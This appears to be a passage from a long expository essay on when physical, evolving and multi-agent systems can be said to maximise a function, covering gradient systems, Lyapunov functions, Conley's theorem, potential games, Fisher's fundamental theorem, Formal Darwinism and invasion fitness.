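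The paper's other objections are weaker. When two mice compete for the cheese, one that walks away may be bluffing or may just have a poor sense of smell, and the computation needed to model such contests grows exponentially with the number of decisions. This is a serious practical problem, but it doesn't show that the mouse has no goal. The paper also reports that a classifier given only the weights of up to 1,000 small neural networks, each trained on one of two tasks, could not tell which task a network had learned. This evidence is limited, because networks with quite different weights can do the same thing, and Xu and Rivera did find a signal in a model's internal activity.

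Both sides draw on Dennett. MacDermott and colleagues adopt his idea that successful prediction justifies talk of goals, so they measure prediction. The sceptics emphasise his view that several interpretations of the same system can be equally good. In practice, the two positions are fairly close. MacDermott and colleagues describe MEG as a measure of the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides, and the sceptics accept that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions.

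Two observers who agree on the variables and the utility function will both calculate 0.19 for the same mouse. Speed also depends on a choice, that of reference frame, since a passenger walking through a train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the ground. But physicists have a rule for converting one speed into the other, and there is no such rule for scores based on different sets of variables.

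## When does a changing system climb a single function?

Scores like MEG depend on which variables the observer chooses. The observer has less choice if we know the exact rule a system follows, as we do for a cooling cup of tea or a ball in a bowl. We can then calculate whether some function of the system's state always rises or always falls over time. Mathematicians usually work with functions that fall, but a system that descends V also climbs −V.

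### Moving straight downhill

Suppose the numbers x₁, x₂ and so on describe the state of a system, and the rule of motion gives the rate at which each one changes, x₁′ = f₁(x), x₂′ = f₂(x) and so on. The gradient of a function V, written ∇V, is the list of V's slopes in each direction, and it points the way V rises fastest. A gradient system follows the rule

x′ = −∇V(x).

A gradient system always moves in the direction in which a function V falls most steeply, at a speed equal to the slope. V changes at the rate −|∇V|², so it keeps falling except where the slope is zero. The system has no momentum, so it moves like a ball in honey and never rolls back and forth.

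*A unified approach to Hamiltonian systems, Poisson systems, gradient systems* gives the example x′ = −2x(x − 1)(2x − 1), y′ = −2y, for which V = x²(x − 1)² + y². V has two minima, at (0, 0) and (1, 0), and a saddle point between them at (½, 0). A system that starts with x below ½ approaches the first minimum, and one that starts with x above ½ approaches the second.

A rule of motion f can be written as a gradient, f = −∇V, only if its Jacobian, the matrix of its partial derivatives, is symmetric. The effect of x₂ on f₁ must equal the effect of x₁ on f₂, and likewise for every other pair of variables, because differentiating V by x₁ and then x₂ gives the same result as the reverse. Conversely, if the Jacobian is symmetric throughout a region without holes, such a V exists there.

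A symmetric Jacobian does not guarantee that a system climbs a single function if the region has a hole. For example, on the plane without its origin, the system x′ = −y/(x² + y²), y′ = x/(x² + y²) has a symmetric Jacobian everywhere, but every point moves in a circle around the origin. On any small patch, the system climbs the angle around the origin. Over a full lap, however, the angle increases by 360° while the system returns to where it started, so no single function works for the whole region.

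The test also depends on the units. If V = x² + xy + y², then x′ = −2x − y and y′ = −x − 2y, and the two cross-effects are both −1. If we measure y in units a tenth as large, so that u = 10y, the same motion becomes x′ = −2x − 0.1u and u′ = −10x − 2u, and the cross-effects are −0.1 and −10. V still falls at the same rate, but the path is no longer the steepest on the new axes. *A geometric decomposition of finite games* (2024) points out that the Jacobian depends on the coordinates. "Steepest" has a definite meaning only if we can compare a step in one variable with a step in another, and there is no obvious way to do this if one is a temperature and the other a weight.

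### From descent to circling

The following family of systems shows how a system can stop following a gradient and still descend a function:

x′ = −ax − cy
y′ = cx − ay

The cross-effects are −c and c, so the Jacobian is symmetric only if c = 0. In that case V = a(x² + y²)/2, and if a is positive, every point moves straight towards the origin.

If a and c are both positive, the system spirals inward. With a = 0.1 and c = 1, each lap reduces its distance from the origin by about 47%. No ordinary gradient flow does this. *Adaptive Susceptibility and Heterogeneity in Contagion Models on Networks* (2019), a paper on epidemics, lists the relevant property, which is that the Jacobian of a gradient system has only real eigenvalues at a rest point. A spiral has complex ones, in this case −a ± ci. Yet x² + y² falls steadily, because its rate of change is

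2x(−ax − cy) + 2y(cx − ay) = −2a(x² + y²).

The terms with c cancel, since turning doesn't change the distance from the origin.

If a = 0 and c is positive, only the turning is left, so the system circles forever. No function of its state can strictly decrease along the path, because it must return to its starting value after each lap. The man who paid to swap lottery tickets in a circle has no utility function for the same reason. The quantity x² + y² is now constant. *Conservative and gradient systems*, a university course note, gives the general condition for a quantity to stay constant, which is that its gradient is everywhere at right angles to the motion.

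The spiral does count as a gradient system in a looser sense that lets the measure of distance vary from place to place. *Every ordinary differential equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system* (Bárta, Chill and Fašangová, 2012) proves that if some function falls strictly wherever the system is moving, one can choose the distances so that the system's path is the steepest way down. For the spiral, this means treating a step along the spiral as short and other steps as long. The theorem leaves out rest points, and *Transformations of ODEs into gradient systems in stationary points* (Bílý, 2014) studies when it extends to them. It can't extend to the centre of the spiral, because any smoothly varying measure of distance is almost constant very close to the centre, and a constant one only stretches the plane, which does not produce a spiral.

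### Lyapunov functions

One line of algebra was enough to show that x² + y² never increases as the spiral system runs, which makes it a Lyapunov function for that system. Such functions are named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, who used them to study stability. Suppose V is zero at a rest point and positive everywhere else. If V never increases, the rest point is stable, so a system that starts close enough to it will stay close. If V strictly decreases everywhere except at the rest point, the rest point is asymptotically stable, so a system that starts nearby also approaches it. According to Kellett (2015), in *Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method*, the method's strength is that it establishes stability without solving the equations of motion.

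The difficulty is to find V, so mathematicians asked whether a suitable V always exists. For asymptotic stability, it does. José Luis Massera gave the first proof for systems whose rule doesn't change with time, or changes periodically. In the summer of 1955 he and Jaroslav Kurzweil submitted more general results within two months of each other. Massera's construction was

V(x) = ∫₀^∞ α(|φ(τ, x)|) dτ.

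Here φ(τ, x) is the state the system reaches from x after time τ, |φ| is that state's distance from the rest point, and α is a suitable weighting function. V adds up the weighted distance from the rest point over all future time, so it falls as the system runs because less of the total remains. In the spiral, the distance after time τ is re^(−aτ), where r is the current distance. If α squares the distance, V = r²/(2a), which is x² + y² again, multiplied by a constant.

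This construction resembles the trivial utility function, since we can write V down only if we already know where the system will go. It is less trivial, because no such V exists for a system that goes round in circles. But saying that a system descends some function to a rest point only means that it settles down. The claim is more informative if we can identify V independently, as we can identify the energy of a ball from its height and speed before working out its path. Kellett notes that some systems that are stable but don't settle don't even have a Lyapunov function that depends on the state alone, although their rule of motion never changes.

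The system's motion also doesn't determine a single ranking of its states. For the spiral with a = 0.1 and c = 1, x² + 1.2y² falls strictly too. It is lower at (1, 0) than at (0, 0.95), with values of 1 and 1.08, whereas x² + y² is higher at (1, 0), with values of 1 and 0.90. Both functions put any two points on the same path in the same order, because both fall as the system moves from one point to the other. They can put points on different paths in different orders, just as two numberings of Mara's flats could differ in how they order flats that she hadn't ranked.

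### Conley's theorem

The mathematician Charles Conley proved in the 1970s that every continuous flow on a compact space, such as a bounded region that includes its edges, divides the space into two parts. One is a recurrent part, where the system comes back or very nearly comes back, and the other is a remainder where it descends a function. This holds even for systems that never settle.

"Very nearly" has an exact meaning. A point is chain recurrent if, for any error ε > 0 and any time T, a finite number of stages can lead from the point back to itself, where each stage follows the flow for at least T and then jumps by less than ε. *Recurrent sets and Lyapunov functions* (Bernardi, Sensi and Wiseman, 2026) states the theorem that there is a continuous function that stays constant along every path in the chain recurrent set and falls strictly along every other path.

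One example is the rule x′ = sin x on the interval from 0 to π. The system is at rest at both ends, and from anywhere in between it moves towards π. Only the two ends are chain recurrent. At every other point, cos x decreases over time at the rate sin²x.

The proof builds the function from attractors, which are sets that all nearby paths approach. Each attractor A has a matching repeller A*, the set of points whose paths never approach A.

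1. Give each point a number from 0 to 1 according to where it lies between A (0) and A* (1).
2. This number may rise for a while if the path wanders, so replace it with the highest value it will ever have from now on. The result never rises.
3. The new number may stay level for a while, so average it over the future, giving more weight to the near future. The average falls strictly all the way from A* to A.
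4. Repeat this for every attractor and add up the results with weights of 1/3, 1/9, 1/27 and so on.

The last step works because the attractors can be listed, and it uses much the same method that produced a utility function for an infinite list of outcomes.

The theorem gives no information about direction where everything is recurrent. If the circling system moves on a disc, small jumps can carry it from any circle to any other, so the whole disc is one recurrent piece and Conley's function is constant on it. If there are several pieces, the dynamics orders them only partially, as *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) explains. In the landscape with two hollows, the system can go from the pass to either hollow but not from one hollow to the other. Conley's function gives the hollows different values, but either may have the lower one. *Existence of Complete Lyapunov Functions with Prescribed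 Orbital Derivative* (Giesl, Hafstein and Suhr, 2022) shows that one can also choose the rate of descent in advance on any compact set outside the recurrent part.

A system can also descend a function at points that are chain recurrent. Suppose a system on a circular track rests anywhere in one quarter and moves clockwise everywhere else. Tiny jumps can carry it across the resting quarter, so every point is chain recurrent. But a function could fall along the moving part and rise again across the resting part, where nothing moves. In 1978 Robert Easton proposed a stricter definition that limits the total length of the jumps. Crossing the resting quarter takes jumps that add up to a quarter of the track, so under his definition only the resting points are recurrent.

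### Several agents

Several agents may each climb their own function without together climbing a single one. In *Differentiable Game Mechanics*, Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues (2019) studied players who each control some of the variables and follow the gradient of their own loss, and saw no reason to expect the players' combined motion to be the gradient of a single function.

The spiral family is a game of this kind. Suppose one player controls x and has the loss ax²/2 + cxy, while the other controls y and has the loss ay²/2 − cxy. If each reduces their own loss by gradient descent, they produce the equations above. The terms with a push each player towards zero, and the terms with c are zero-sum. In an example from Letcher and colleagues, a = 0 and c = 1, and the players circle for ever. When both constants are positive, x² + y² falls steadily, although neither player is trying to reduce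 it.

Letcher and colleagues were interested in such games because some neural networks learn this way. In a generative adversarial network, one network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The two have no common objective, so there is no single measure of progress, and neither network's loss is a useful guide to image quality.

In 1996, Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley developed the corresponding idea for players who choose between separate options. A game has a potential if some function φ of everyone's choices changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes their choice. Yildiz (2024) writes in *Potential Games* that the players' incentives work as though everyone had a common payoff, despite considerable conflict.

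The prisoner's dilemma is such a game. Two players each cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

| Choices | Potential | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0 | 6 |
| One defects | 2 | 5 |
| Both defect | 3 | 2 |

The first player to defect gains 5 − 3 = 2, so the potential rises from 0 to 2. The other then gains 1 − 0 = 1 by defecting too, which raises the potential to 3. Meanwhile their joint payoff falls from 6 to 2 and both end up worse off, so the potential doesn't measure the welfare of either player or of the pair. If animals play a game like this for food, mean fitness can fall in the same way. *Potential Games*, a set of lecture slides, uses payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, so defecting always gains 1 and the potential equals the number of defectors.

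*Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) explains how the potential can rise while the joint payoff falls. It separates out the part of each player's payoff that the player can't influence, called the nonstrategic component. In this game, that component is the player's average payoff over their own two options, which is 4 if the other player cooperates and 0.5 if the other defects. The two players' components add up to 8 if both cooperate, 4.5 if one defects and 1 if both do. Subtracting them leaves joint payoffs of −2, 0.5 and 1, which rise with defection, so all the harm from defection comes from the nonstrategic component, which has no effect on either player's incentives.

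A game with two players and two options each has a potential only if the gains from each switch add up to zero when the players take turns switching through all four outcomes and back to the start. In the prisoner's dilemma, the players can defect in turn and then return to cooperation in turn, and their gains are 2, 1, −1 and −2. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and one wins a penny from the other if the coins match but loses a penny if they don't. Starting from two heads, the player who wants a mismatch gains 2 by switching to tails. The other player then gains 2 by switching as well, and two more switches, each gaining 2, bring back two heads. A potential would have to rise by 8 and also return to its starting value, so matching pennies has none. Candogan and colleagues call games like this harmonic, and prove that every finite game is the sum of a potential, a harmonic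 and a nonstrategic component.

If a finite game has a potential and the players change their choices one at a time, only when doing so improves their own payoff, they must eventually stop at a Nash equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing alone. If they change simultaneously, they may never reach one. Suppose two friends want to spend the day together, but one has gone to the lake and the other to the cinema. If each goes to find the other at the same moment, they swap places, and they could keep doing so indefinitely. The potential never rises, even though their interests agree completely.

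### World utility

A potential comes from the incentives that the players already have. A designer can instead start with the function that the group should climb and look for incentives that make the group climb it. Wolpert (2003), in *Theory of Collective Intelligence*, calls this function the world utility, G, which ranks every possible state of the whole system. The system's components act as though they were maximising private utilities. The designer chooses these utilities, and perhaps the number of agents and what each one controls, so that G ends up high. Wolpert's framework makes no assumptions about how the agents work internally.

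G therefore ranks all the states even if the agents never climb it. In the prisoner's dilemma, a designer might take the joint payoff as G. Defecting against a cooperator raises the defector's payoff by 2 but lowers G by 1. Suppose the designer charges each defector a fine of 3, which doesn't count towards G. Defecting then lowers the defector's private utility by 1 if the other player cooperates and by 2 if the other defects, and it lowers G in both cases. Wolpert calls a system factored if, as in this game with the fine, every change within an agent's control moves its private utility and G in the same direction.

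The easiest way to make a system factored is to give every agent G as its private utility. But in a large group, one agent's choice makes little difference to G, so the agent has trouble learning which choices help. Each agent's private utility can instead be the difference between G and what G would have been without that agent's contribution, which Wolpert calls the Wonderful Life utility. The agent can't change the amount subtracted, so G is an exact potential for the resulting game. Wolpert reports that private utilities of this kind have produced values of G up to orders of magnitude higher than giving everyone G did.

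Even then, the agents may not reach the highest value of G. At a Nash equilibrium of a factored system, no agent can raise G by changing only its own action, but several agents might be able to raise it together. Suppose G is 2 if the friends are both at the lake, 1 if they are both at the cinema, and 0 if they are apart. Once they are both at the cinema, either would lower G by leaving alone, so they stay there.

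## Does natural selection maximise fitness?

Many biologists think that natural selection increases a wild population's mean fitness, even though no designer chose mean fitness as the population's world utility. In population genetics, the fitness of a genotype (the combination of gene versions that an organism carries) is the average number of offspring that organisms with that genotype leave. If all survivors breed equally well, the chance of surviving to breed can be used instead. Mean fitness is the average fitness across the whole population.

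Biologists in different fields disagree about whether natural selection maximises fitness. In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, Birch quotes ecology textbooks that take it for granted that it does, and reports that most population geneticists doubt that anyone can justify the claim.

### One gene with constant fitness

The claim holds in a simple case. Suppose a gene has two versions, or alleles, A and a, and every organism inherits one copy from each parent. A newborn survives to breed with probability 0.8 if it has AA, 1 if it has Aa, and 0.2 if it has aa. The numbers are invented, but they follow the pattern of sickle-cell anaemia, in which one copy of an allele protects against malaria and two copies cause a serious disease.

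If a fraction p of all copies are A and mating is random, newborns are AA with probability p², Aa with probability 2p(1 − p) and aa with probability (1 − p)². Mean fitness is then

w̄ = 0.8p² + 2p(1 − p) + 0.2(1 − p)² = 0.84 − (p − 0.8)².

Mean fitness has a single peak, at p = 0.8. If p starts at 0.5, mean fitness is 0.75. More copies of a than of A die, so A makes up 60% of the copies among the survivors, and mean fitness in the next generation is 0.80. It rises to 0.82 in the generation after that and eventually settles at 0.84, when p reaches 0.8.

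In 1932, Sewall Wright pictured evolution as a climb up an "adaptive landscape" whose height is mean fitness. Around 1959, several mathematicians proved that selection never lowers mean fitness when there is one gene, mating is random and survival rates are constant.

Even here, the peak is only the highest mean fitness that random mating allows. At p = 0.8, 32% of newborns have the best genotype, Aa. A population consisting entirely of Aa would have a mean fitness of 1, but a quarter of its offspring would be AA and a quarter aa, so mean fitness would drop to 0.75 in the next generation.

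The model also leaves out luck. *Selection of the fittest or selection of the luckiest* (2025) simulates organisms that inherit a certain fitness but express it with random variation, and lets only the most successful reproduce. Moderately strict selection preserves the best genotypes, but if selection is too strict, the few organisms that reproduce are mostly the lucky ones, and the population loses them.

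### Two genes

Suppose now that survival depends on two genes together:

| | BB | Bb | bb |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Aa | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| aa | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

At first, half of all eggs and sperm carry A with B, and the other half carry a with b. Newborns are therefore 25% AABB, 50% AaBb and 25% aabb, and mean fitness is 0.9. But if the genes are on different chromosomes, AaBb parents also produce Ab and aB eggs and sperm, and many of the resulting offspring have a survival rate of only 0.6. Mean fitness falls to 0.78, then to 0.76, and settles at 0.75. All four alleles have a frequency of one half throughout, and 0.75 is the lowest mean fitness that a randomly mating population with those frequencies can have.

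In 1964 the statistician P. A. P. Moran proved three results about mean fitness, which Deakin (1973) lists in *The Effect of Epistasis in the Standard Two-Locus Model*. Mean fitness does not depend on allele frequencies alone, it can fall from one generation to the next, and a population's equilibria are generally not stationary points of mean fitness. According to Birch, Moran thought these results refuted the idea of an adaptive landscape.

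In such a population, another quantity may still change steadily in one direction. Hastings (1987), in *Monotonic Change of the Mean Phenotype in Two-Locus Models*, studied a class of two-gene models in which organisms with an intermediate trait do best. Mean fitness doesn't steadily rise or fall in these models, but the average trait's distance from the optimum steadily shrinks. That distance is therefore a Lyapunov function, which Hastings used to prove where the population ends up.

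One could also attribute the failure to maximise fitness to sexual reproduction rather than selection. In the example, AB and ab do better than Ab and aB in every generation until the end, but sexual reproduction keeps breaking up these combinations. This argument doesn't work if fitness depends on what other organisms do.

### Fitness that depends on others

Suppose animals reproduce by cloning, meet partners at random, and leave as many offspring as their payoff in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. If a fraction x of them cooperate, a cooperator leaves 3x offspring on average and a defector leaves 1 + 4x. Defectors always leave more, so they spread. As they do, mean fitness, which is 1 + 3x − x², falls continuously from 3 when everyone cooperates to 1 when everyone defects. The model has no mutation or sexual reproduction, so selection alone causes the fall.

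Models of this kind can use a table to record how well each type does against each other type. According to *Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics* (2026), the rule that mean fitness always rises holds only if this table is symmetric, meaning that both partners in a meeting do equally well. The table for the prisoner's dilemma is not symmetric, because a defector who meets a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The model with one gene does have a symmetric table, since an A paired with an a has the same survival rate as an a paired with an A.

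Other species can change fitness too. Bees' colour vision and the colours of the flowers they visit are suited to each other. *What is computational neuroscience?*, a series of blog posts, takes this as a sign that the criterion of success changes during evolution. Saying that reproduction is always the criterion doesn't explain why people talk and worms don't, because it is equally true of both.

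Researchers have tried to find a better function than mean fitness. *The invariance and non-decreasing expectation of an evolutionary path characteristic* (2025) looks for a property of populations whose expected value doesn't fall when selection is weak, even if fitness depends on what others do. Bettencourt, Grandison and Kemp (2025), in *Redefining Fitness*, redefine a type's fitness as how well it predicts its environment, and conclude that in the long run selection maximises the information a population holds about its surroundings. Sarkar, in *Formal Darwinism*, finds it implausible that selection of this kind maximises anything closely related to fitness. Even if a substitute succeeded, the claim about mean fitness would still be false, as the example of the defectors shows.

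### Fisher's fundamental theorem

In 1930 the geneticist R. A. Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which equates the rate of increase in a population's fitness with its genetic variance in fitness. Since a variance can't be negative, the theorem seems to imply that mean fitness never falls.

In organisms that clone themselves and have constant fitness, natural selection raises mean fitness but does not maximise it. Suppose half of a population leave one offspring each and half leave three. The mean is 2 and the variance is 1. In the next generation, three-quarters belong to the better type, so the mean is 2.5. The increase equals the variance divided by the mean. *Cumulants, Moments and Selection* (2025) points out that it equals the variance itself only if one measures fitness as a continuous growth rate. *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*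 (2026) adds a separate term for mutation. Without mutation, according to *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), mean fitness stops rising when it reaches that of the fittest type in the original population, even if a much better type was possible.

Analysing selection under sexual reproduction requires Fisher's idea of an average effect. This assigns each allele a number so that the sum of the numbers for an organism's two copies is the best least-squares prediction of its fitness. In the first example, with p = 0.5, the numbers are 0.525 for A and 0.225 for a, so replacing an a with an A adds 0.3 to predicted fitness.

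| Genotype | Survival | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.8 | 1.05 |
| Aa | 1 | 0.75 |
| aa | 0.2 | 0.45 |

The variance of the predictions across the population is the additive genetic variance, σ²_A, which is 0.045 here. For separate generations, the theorem is

Δ_F w̄ = σ²_A / w̄.

The left side is the change in mean fitness that would occur if allele frequencies changed as they actually do but every allele kept its old average effect. In the example, the right side is 0.045/0.75 = 0.06. The left side is also 0.06, because the frequency of A rises by 0.1, each organism has two copies of the gene, and replacing an a with an A adds 0.3. But mean fitness rises by only 0.05, from 0.75 to 0.80. When A is more common, replacing an a with an A adds only 0.2, and this change in the average effects accounts for the difference of 0.01.

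George Price proposed this reading in 1972, and Warren Ewens brought it into mainstream population genetics in 1989. Under this reading, the theorem is exactly true even in populations where mean fitness falls, which explains how Fisher could believe in it after constructing such a population himself. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (2026) takes the same approach and treats Fisher's term as one part of an exact expression for the total change.

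The dispute is now over whether Fisher's part is the part that selection causes. Steven Frank and Alan Grafen treat it that way, Ewens does not, and Price accepted the idea but expressed reservations later in the same paper. The prisoner's dilemma shows that Fisher's part can be positive while mean fitness falls. If half of the animals cooperate, cooperators leave 1.5 offspring each and defectors leave 3, so a generation later only a third cooperate. With the old fitnesses, the mean would have risen from 2.25 to 2.5, the 0.25 increase that the theorem gives, but it actually falls to 1.89.

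Birch argues that one can't credit selection with the gain of 0.25 and blame something else for the other 0.61. Mean fitness falls because selection has made defectors more common. This seems right to me both arithmetically and causally, and it applies wherever an allele's effect depends on how common it is.

The philosopher Samir Okasha suggested in 2008 that Fisher's part is the change due to selection in a constant environment, where an allele's "environment" includes all the other genes around it. Birch replies that selection can't act in a constant environment of this kind, because selection itself changes the mix of genes. The amended claim is then only that mean fitness rises when alleles don't interact and an individual's fitness doesn't depend on other individuals, which biologists already knew. Birch prefers Ewens's more modest reading, that Fisher's part is the change one can calculate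 without knowing who mates with whom.

### Four kinds of maximisation

Ecologists who study behaviour usually have individual animals in mind, not the population average. They ask what an animal would do if it were trying to maximise its own fitness, and then check whether real animals do that. Birch therefore separates four claims:

| Quantity | Where a population is stable | Where selection drives it |
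|---|---|---|
| Mean fitness | Exactly where mean fitness is at a maximum | Towards higher mean fitness |
| Each organism's fitness | Exactly where every organism has its best feasible phenotype | Towards such a point |

A phenotype is an organism's observable traits, including its behaviour. The example with one gene fits the first row but not the second, since most organisms at the stable point don't have the best phenotype. The prisoner's dilemma fits the second row but not the first, since once all the animals defect, none could do better by cooperating, but mean fitness is as low as it can be. The example with two genes fits neither row.

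Grafen's Formal Darwinism project concerns the second row. Grafen, in *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging*, hopes to justify the ecologists' analogy by connecting the mathematics of gene frequencies with that of optimisation. For gene frequencies, he uses a form of Price's equation,

Δp̄ = Cov(w, p) / w̄,

where w is an organism's number of offspring and p is any score that offspring inherit by averaging their parents' contributions, such as the share of an organism's copies that are A. The average score rises if organisms with high scores leave more offspring. For optimisation, he uses a set of feasible phenotypes and a quantity to maximise, which is expected fitness relative to the population average.

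Two further ideas connect the halves. There is scope for selection if some inherited score, real or hypothetical, would change on average. There is potential for positive selection if some feasible phenotype would spread if it were present. Grafen proved four links in 2002:

1. If every organism has the best phenotype, there is neither scope nor potential.
2. If all fall equally short of the best, there is potential but no scope.
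3. If organisms differ in fitness, there is scope, and the frequency of every gene changes by its covariance with relative fitness.
4. If there is neither scope nor potential, every organism has the best phenotype.

The proofs assume that there is no mutation, that parents pass on both copies of a gene equally often, that all organisms face the same problem, and that fitness doesn't depend on what others do. Later work relaxed the last assumption for some social behaviour.

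Birch accepts the links but denies that they establish either claim in the second row, because none of them is about whether a population is stable. A population in which every organism is Aa has neither scope nor potential, but it changes as soon as it breeds. At p = 0.8 the population doesn't change, even though there is scope, because organisms differ, and potential, because a heritable way of always surviving would spread. The links are also compatible with endless cycles like those in rock-paper-scissors, where each type spreads at the expense of the last and nothing improves. In *Adaptation, fitness and the selection-optimality links* (2014), Okasha and Paternotte add that the links hold even if genetic constraints are strong, so they can't show that selection produces well-adapted behaviour. They suggest treating the links as axioms for what "fitness" should mean.

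Selection might still maximise fitness over a longer period. The biologist Peter Hammerstein compared an evolving population to a streetcar that makes temporary stops before its final one. The population at p = 0.8 is at a temporary stop, because a mutant allele that protected against malaria without causing disease would spread. But such a mutation has to appear before the environment changes, and no theorem can guarantee that. Grafen also can't use this argument, because his framework excludes mutation.

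### The Formal Darwinists' replies

Grafen says in *Formalizing Darwinism and inclusive fitness theory* that people who think selection maximises nothing have misunderstood what fitness maximisation means. This is a fair answer to critics who cite only falling mean fitness, but it doesn't address Birch's objection to the links, which is about individual organisms. In his response to commentators on *The formal darwinism project in outline* (2014), Grafen admits some overselling and leaves open whether an optimisation programme is the right way to represent design.

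A more practical defence relies on inclusive fitness, a quantity that W. D. Hamilton introduced in 1964 to explain why animals help their relatives. It leaves out the offspring an animal has because of help from others and adds the offspring that others gain through its actions, weighted by relatedness r, which is one half for full siblings. Helping spreads if rb > c, where b is the number of offspring the recipient gains and c is the number the helper loses. For example, selection favours giving up one offspring if a full sister gains three as a result, but not if she gains only one.

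This calculation assumes that the effects of different actions add up, which they may not. Two hunters together may catch more than twice as much as one. Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, concede this. They adopt a compromise from Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, which is that the assumptions are approximately true if selection is weak in a particular way. Suppose a mutation makes an animal cooperate on one extra occasion in a thousand. A relative with the same mutation will rarely cooperate on the same extra occasion, so the mutation's effects nearly add up even if the effects of cooperation in general don't.

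Levin and Grafen also argue that field biologists have no workable alternative to inclusive fitness. Counting offspring predicts gene frequencies in more models, but biologists would have to know which animals carry which genes, and they usually don't. Levin and Grafen acknowledge that researchers adopt the working hypothesis that organisms maximise inclusive fitness and usually can't test it directly. Its many successful predictions are good evidence that it is a useful approximation, but they don't show that it holds in every case.

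Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, argue that selection could lead organisms to maximise a quantity only if they control it and selection favours genes that increase it. They use these conditions to reject a rival measure, "folk inclusive fitness", which includes the offspring an animal has because others helped it. Suppose a gene makes full siblings help one another, with b = 3 and c = 2. Hamilton's rule gives 0.5 × 3 − 2 = −0.5, so the gene declines. The folk measure counts the 1.5 twice, once for giving help and once for receiving it, which gives 3 − 2 = 1 and wrongly predicts that the gene will spread.

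*What's wrong with evolutionary biology?* describes another defence, that the theory succeeds because it isolates the optimising part of evolutionary change. This defence faces the same difficulty as Fisher's theorem, since the rest of the change may also be an effect of selection.

Birch proposes looking for conditions under which selection does maximise fitness, and testing whether they held for a given trait. If an animal's behaviour is close to the best available, that is a clue that its ancestors had a suitable mating system, enough useful mutations and a fairly stable environment. The blog post *The eureka fallacy of optimization* similarly argues that researchers in other sciences should show that optimisation is happening before they use it as an explanation.

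### Who is the optimiser?

"Selection maximises fitness" and "organisms maximise fitness" can also refer to different agents. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Okasha distinguishes biologists who treat an organism as an agent with goals from those who treat selection itself as an agent that chooses among variants. He is more sympathetic to treating organisms as agents, provided that an organism's traits all serve a single overall goal.

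Genes don't always cooperate to that extent. An allele that gets into more than half of a male's sperm can spread even if it makes him less healthy. Levin and Grafen think such cases are limited, because most genes in an organism benefit from the same things and tend to suppress those that don't. According to *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians*, selection changes gene frequencies, but purposeful design appears in whole organisms and a few tightly integrated groups.

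Even a well-designed organism need not have fitness as its goal. The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides argue that organisms execute adaptations and do not pursue fitness, an idea Yudkowsky popularised in a 2007 essay. A taste for sugar helped people's ancestors get enough energy, but following the same taste in a supermarket may make someone ill. Selection among alternatives took place over many generations of ancestors, much as the search behind Shannon's dictionary machine took place before the game.

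People also search among plans for one that achieves what they want, which makes them explicit optimisers by Hubinger and colleagues' definition. But they seldom want to leave as many descendants as possible. A couple who could have raised five children may plan for years, and use contraception, to have two.

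## When does evolution follow a single ranking of traits?

Selection could favour traits in a fixed order, with better types always replacing worse ones, even if it doesn't maximise fitness. Whether it does depends on what happens when a new type appears. A mutant starts out rare, so it barely affects the conditions around it. The types that are already common, called residents, largely determine those conditions by eating food, occupying nest sites and spreading diseases.

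Invasion fitness is the long-run growth rate of a rare mutant in the environment the residents create. In *When Does Evolution Optimise?* (2008), Metz, Mylius and Diekmann write it as ρ(X, E), where X is the mutant's trait (or list of traits) and E is everything outside an individual that affects its survival and reproduction. A mutant with positive ρ can spread, although its first few carriers may die by chance, and a mutant with negative ρ dies out. A resident's own ρ is zero, because a population that kept growing would become infinite and one that kept shrinking would disappear.

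Biologists often claim that evolution maximises R₀, the average number of offspring in a lifetime, and also that crowding keeps R₀ equal to 1. Writing the environment E explicitly shows how both can be true. A resident has an R₀ of 1 in the environment it creates, and evolution stops when every other possible type would have an R₀ below 1 in that same environment.

### One resource

Suppose microbes live on a single nutrient at level R, and each type grows at the rate bR − d, where b is its gain from the nutrient and d is its death rate. A type with b = 2 and d = 1 multiplies when R is above 0.5. As it multiplies, it eats more, so R falls to 0.5 and stays there. A mutant with b = 3 and d = 1.2 grows at 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.3 when R is 0.5, so it spreads and lowers R to 0.4. The first type's growth rate is then 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, so it dies out.

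Every type has a break-even resource level d/b, and a newcomer can invade exactly when its level is lower than the resident's. Evolution in this model therefore minimises the resource level. A type that grows faster when food is plentiful can still lose. At R = 1, a type with b = 4 and d = 1.8 grows at 2.2, compared with 1.8 for the type that holds R at 0.4, but it loses because its break-even level is 0.45.

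Ecologists call the break-even level R*, a name David Tilman introduced in 1982. Metz and colleagues cite laboratory experiments from 1976 and 1980 that support the rule. These experiments tested competition between types that were already present, but mutation only adds more competitors.

### The general condition

An optimisation principle is a function of traits whose maximum gives the outcome of evolution under any constraint on which traits are possible. Metz and colleagues proved that one exists exactly when there are functions ψ of the trait and φ of the environment such that

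sign ρ(X, E) = sign [ψ(X) + φ(E)].

One can think of ψ as a type's ability to cope and φ as the quality of the environment. In the nutrient example, ψ = −d/b and φ = R. The growth rate is b(ψ + φ), which always has the same sign as ψ + φ.

The condition is sufficient because a resident's fitness is zero, so φ in its environment must equal −ψ(resident), and a newcomer can invade if and only if its ψ is higher than the resident's. Every successful invasion raises ψ and lowers φ, so evolution ends in the worst environment in which any of the possible types can survive. Metz and colleagues therefore call φ a pessimisation principle.

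The condition is also necessary because "any constraint" includes constraints that allow only two types. A function that gives the right outcome in every such case must rank the winner of each pair above the loser. Assigning each environment the value −ψ of the type that lives in it then gives the equation.

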